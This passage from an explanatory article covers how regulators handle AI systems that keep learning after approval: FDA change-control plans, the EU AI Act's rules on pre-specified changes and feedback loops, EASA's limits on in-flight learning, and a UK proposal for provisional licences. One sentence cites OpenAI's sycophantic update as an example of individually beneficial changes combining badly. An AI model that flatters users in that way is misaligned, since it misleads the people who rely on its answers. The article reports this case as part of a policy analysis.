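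2. **Modification protocol.** The maker sets out how it will collect data and keep the test data separate, how and when it will retrain the model, which results count as a pass, and how it will install the update and inform users. For the hospital model, a pass might mean a sensitivity of at least 88 per cent overall and at least 85 per cent in every age group.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers what could happen when several changes combine. OpenAI's sycophantic update shows why combinations matter, since each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

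The plan therefore works as an update gate, because the maker can use it to install a retrained model only if the model passes tests the FDA has approved in advance. To change the tests, the maker generally has to return to the FDA.

A change can also pass every test and still fall outside the plan. In a 2019 discussion paper that led to this policy, the FDA described hypothetical software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The maker plans to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity, and a retrained version that does so needs no new review. But if the maker finds that the new version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to advertise this, it has to make a new submission, because the plan did not include prediction. Even if the software is harmless as an alarm, using it to forecast can be dangerous if doctors take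 the absence of a warning to mean that a patient will be safe for the next 15 minutes.

To guard against bio-creep, the protocol should compare every version with the one the FDA reviewed, not only with the version before it. The 2022 law applies a similar principle between devices. Many makers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared before those changes.

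A plan may allow both automatic and manual updates, and it may let copies of a device at different sites change in different ways. Local updates suit hospitals with unusual patients, but each one needs its own test. The comparison described in the previous section needed 12,500 patients in order to include about 250 who deteriorated. A company that pools records from 40 hospitals could collect that many quickly, but a hospital that admits 5,000 patients a year would need two and a half years to test one update of its own. A smaller test would raise the risk of approving a bad update or rejecting a good one.

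### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, explicitly allows high-risk systems to keep learning after they go on sale. Normally, a system that has passed its conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) needs another one after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider had determined and described in the technical documentation by the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the FDA reviews each plan, while the Act requires review by someone outside the company only for some products. Providers of AI safety components for the supply of water, gas or electricity carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

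Under Article 15 of the Act, providers of systems that continue to learn must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the inputs for future operations. They must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

This rule covers false alarms that corrupt a hospital's records. Correct alerts also distort the records, but a provider who reads "biased outputs" narrowly could conclude that this distortion needs no correction. Under the safer reading, the provider checks every way the model's outputs affect its later training data, whether those outputs were right or wrong.

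Under the 2024 text, these requirements would apply to most listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so the original dates are no longer reliable.

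The Act's requirements apply to aviation through aviation law, so EASA is writing its own rules. EASA has to take account of the part of the Act that contains the rule on feedback loops, but the exemption for changes determined in advance is in a different part. The Act's acceptance of learning systems therefore does not oblige EASA to approve one, and an aviation rule can exclude online learning without contradicting the Act.

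### Continuing change under supervision

*Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers* (Yesil, 2026) describes a UK commission's recommendation for more gradual approval of medical AI. A model would first receive a provisional licence, like a learner driver's, and work under strict limits while its makers gathered evidence of its safety in real clinics. Monitoring would continue throughout the model's life. These were recommendations in September 2026, and such a licence would need rules to put it into effect.

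Under ordinary approval, a model that works in a large teaching hospital can still fail in a rural clinic. Staged authorisation deals well with this weakness, and would help with frozen models as much as with learning ones. Whether it could make online learning safe depends on what the supervisors can do. A driving instructor sees the same road as the learner and may have a second brake pedal, but a hospital that reviews a model's results every three months has nothing comparable. A model that updates itself nightly could go through about 90 versions between reviews.

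Yesil's main objection is that continuous monitoring would move much of the work from software companies to hospitals, when the National Health Service already has old computer systems and too few staff. Without money for monitoring, provisional licences could delay useful tools. A small hospital might also take years to see enough deteriorating patients to notice a decline in the model's performance. Pooling results from many hospitals would make detection much faster, but somebody would have to collect them in a common form and have the authority to suspend the model everywhere.

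### Are the rules too strict or too loose?

Critics who call the rules too strict point to the harm that delay can do. Patients and equipment change, and an approved model can become outdated, as sepsis models did during the pandemic. If every correction must wait for review, people keep using a version that its makers already know how to improve. In aviation the wait may be very long. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any system that shares tasks with people, or acts subject to their override, before 2035.

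Part of this complaint is mistaken, because EASA's rules allow a maker to train an improved version of a model and submit it. The rules prohibit only changes that nobody has examined. The loss is greatest when there is no time to examine a change, such as when an aircraft has just lost part of its tail. A ban on all learning in flight rules out any benefit from adapting in such cases, although nobody has yet shown that existing adaptive controllers could provide it reliably in civil aircraft.

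Critics on the other side point out that makers design and run their own tests. Under an FDA plan, the agency approves the protocol, but the company gathers the data, trains the model, runs the evaluation and decides whether the model passed. An adapting system cannot alter the protocol, so the check can be external to the system, but the company running it gains from a pass. Even a company that does not cheat might test on records from hospitals with unusually good data, or treat an awkward result as an error in the labels. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, raised a related worry, telling Halldale that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and that the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding.

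A hypothetical example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a maker produces 50 updates to a widely used medical model. Forty-nine would each prevent one death a month, and one is harmful. A full review takes five months and always catches the harmful update. The maker's own test under an approved plan takes half a month but may miss it. The table gives total deaths from delay and from the harmful update, depending on how many people that update would kill before anyone withdrew it.

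| Rule | Harmful update kills 100 | Harmful update kills 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 1,000 |
| Maker's test, catches it 80% of the time | 45 | 225 |
| Maker's test, catches it 50% of the time | 75 | 525 |
| Full review | 245 | 245 |

With a good test, the approved plan does best in both columns. If the test catches only half of harmful updates and the harm spreads widely, full review is much better. If each good update prevented one death a year instead of one a month, the delay from full review would lead to only about 20 deaths in total, and full review would do best in the second column even with the good test.

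This supports different rules for different fields. A strict rule suits an airliner's flight controls because they are already very safe, so delaying an improvement usually does little harm, while a shared fault could kill hundreds of people. A hospital model may be far from its best and may lose accuracy every year, which makes a plan more attractive if the maker's tests are good. Regulators can make a plan more likely to work by keeping some test data hidden from the maker, requiring makers to publish their results, and insisting on staged release. They could also easily add the full expert review every couple of years that Feng and colleagues suggest.

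A better-founded criticism of the strict rules is that they classify systems by whether they learn, when the danger depends on what the learning can change. If a small learning model chose among the water heater's ten approved settings, a ban on online learning would treat that heater like the one that redesigns its own neural network. EASA (2026) has already accepted a more flexible principle for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does if people rely on them without that check. Extending this to onboard systems would be a much larger step, because a flight controller's output takes effect at once, before anyone could verify it. But a regulator could begin by allowing adaptation within a proven range, with a device that does not learn enforcing the limits.
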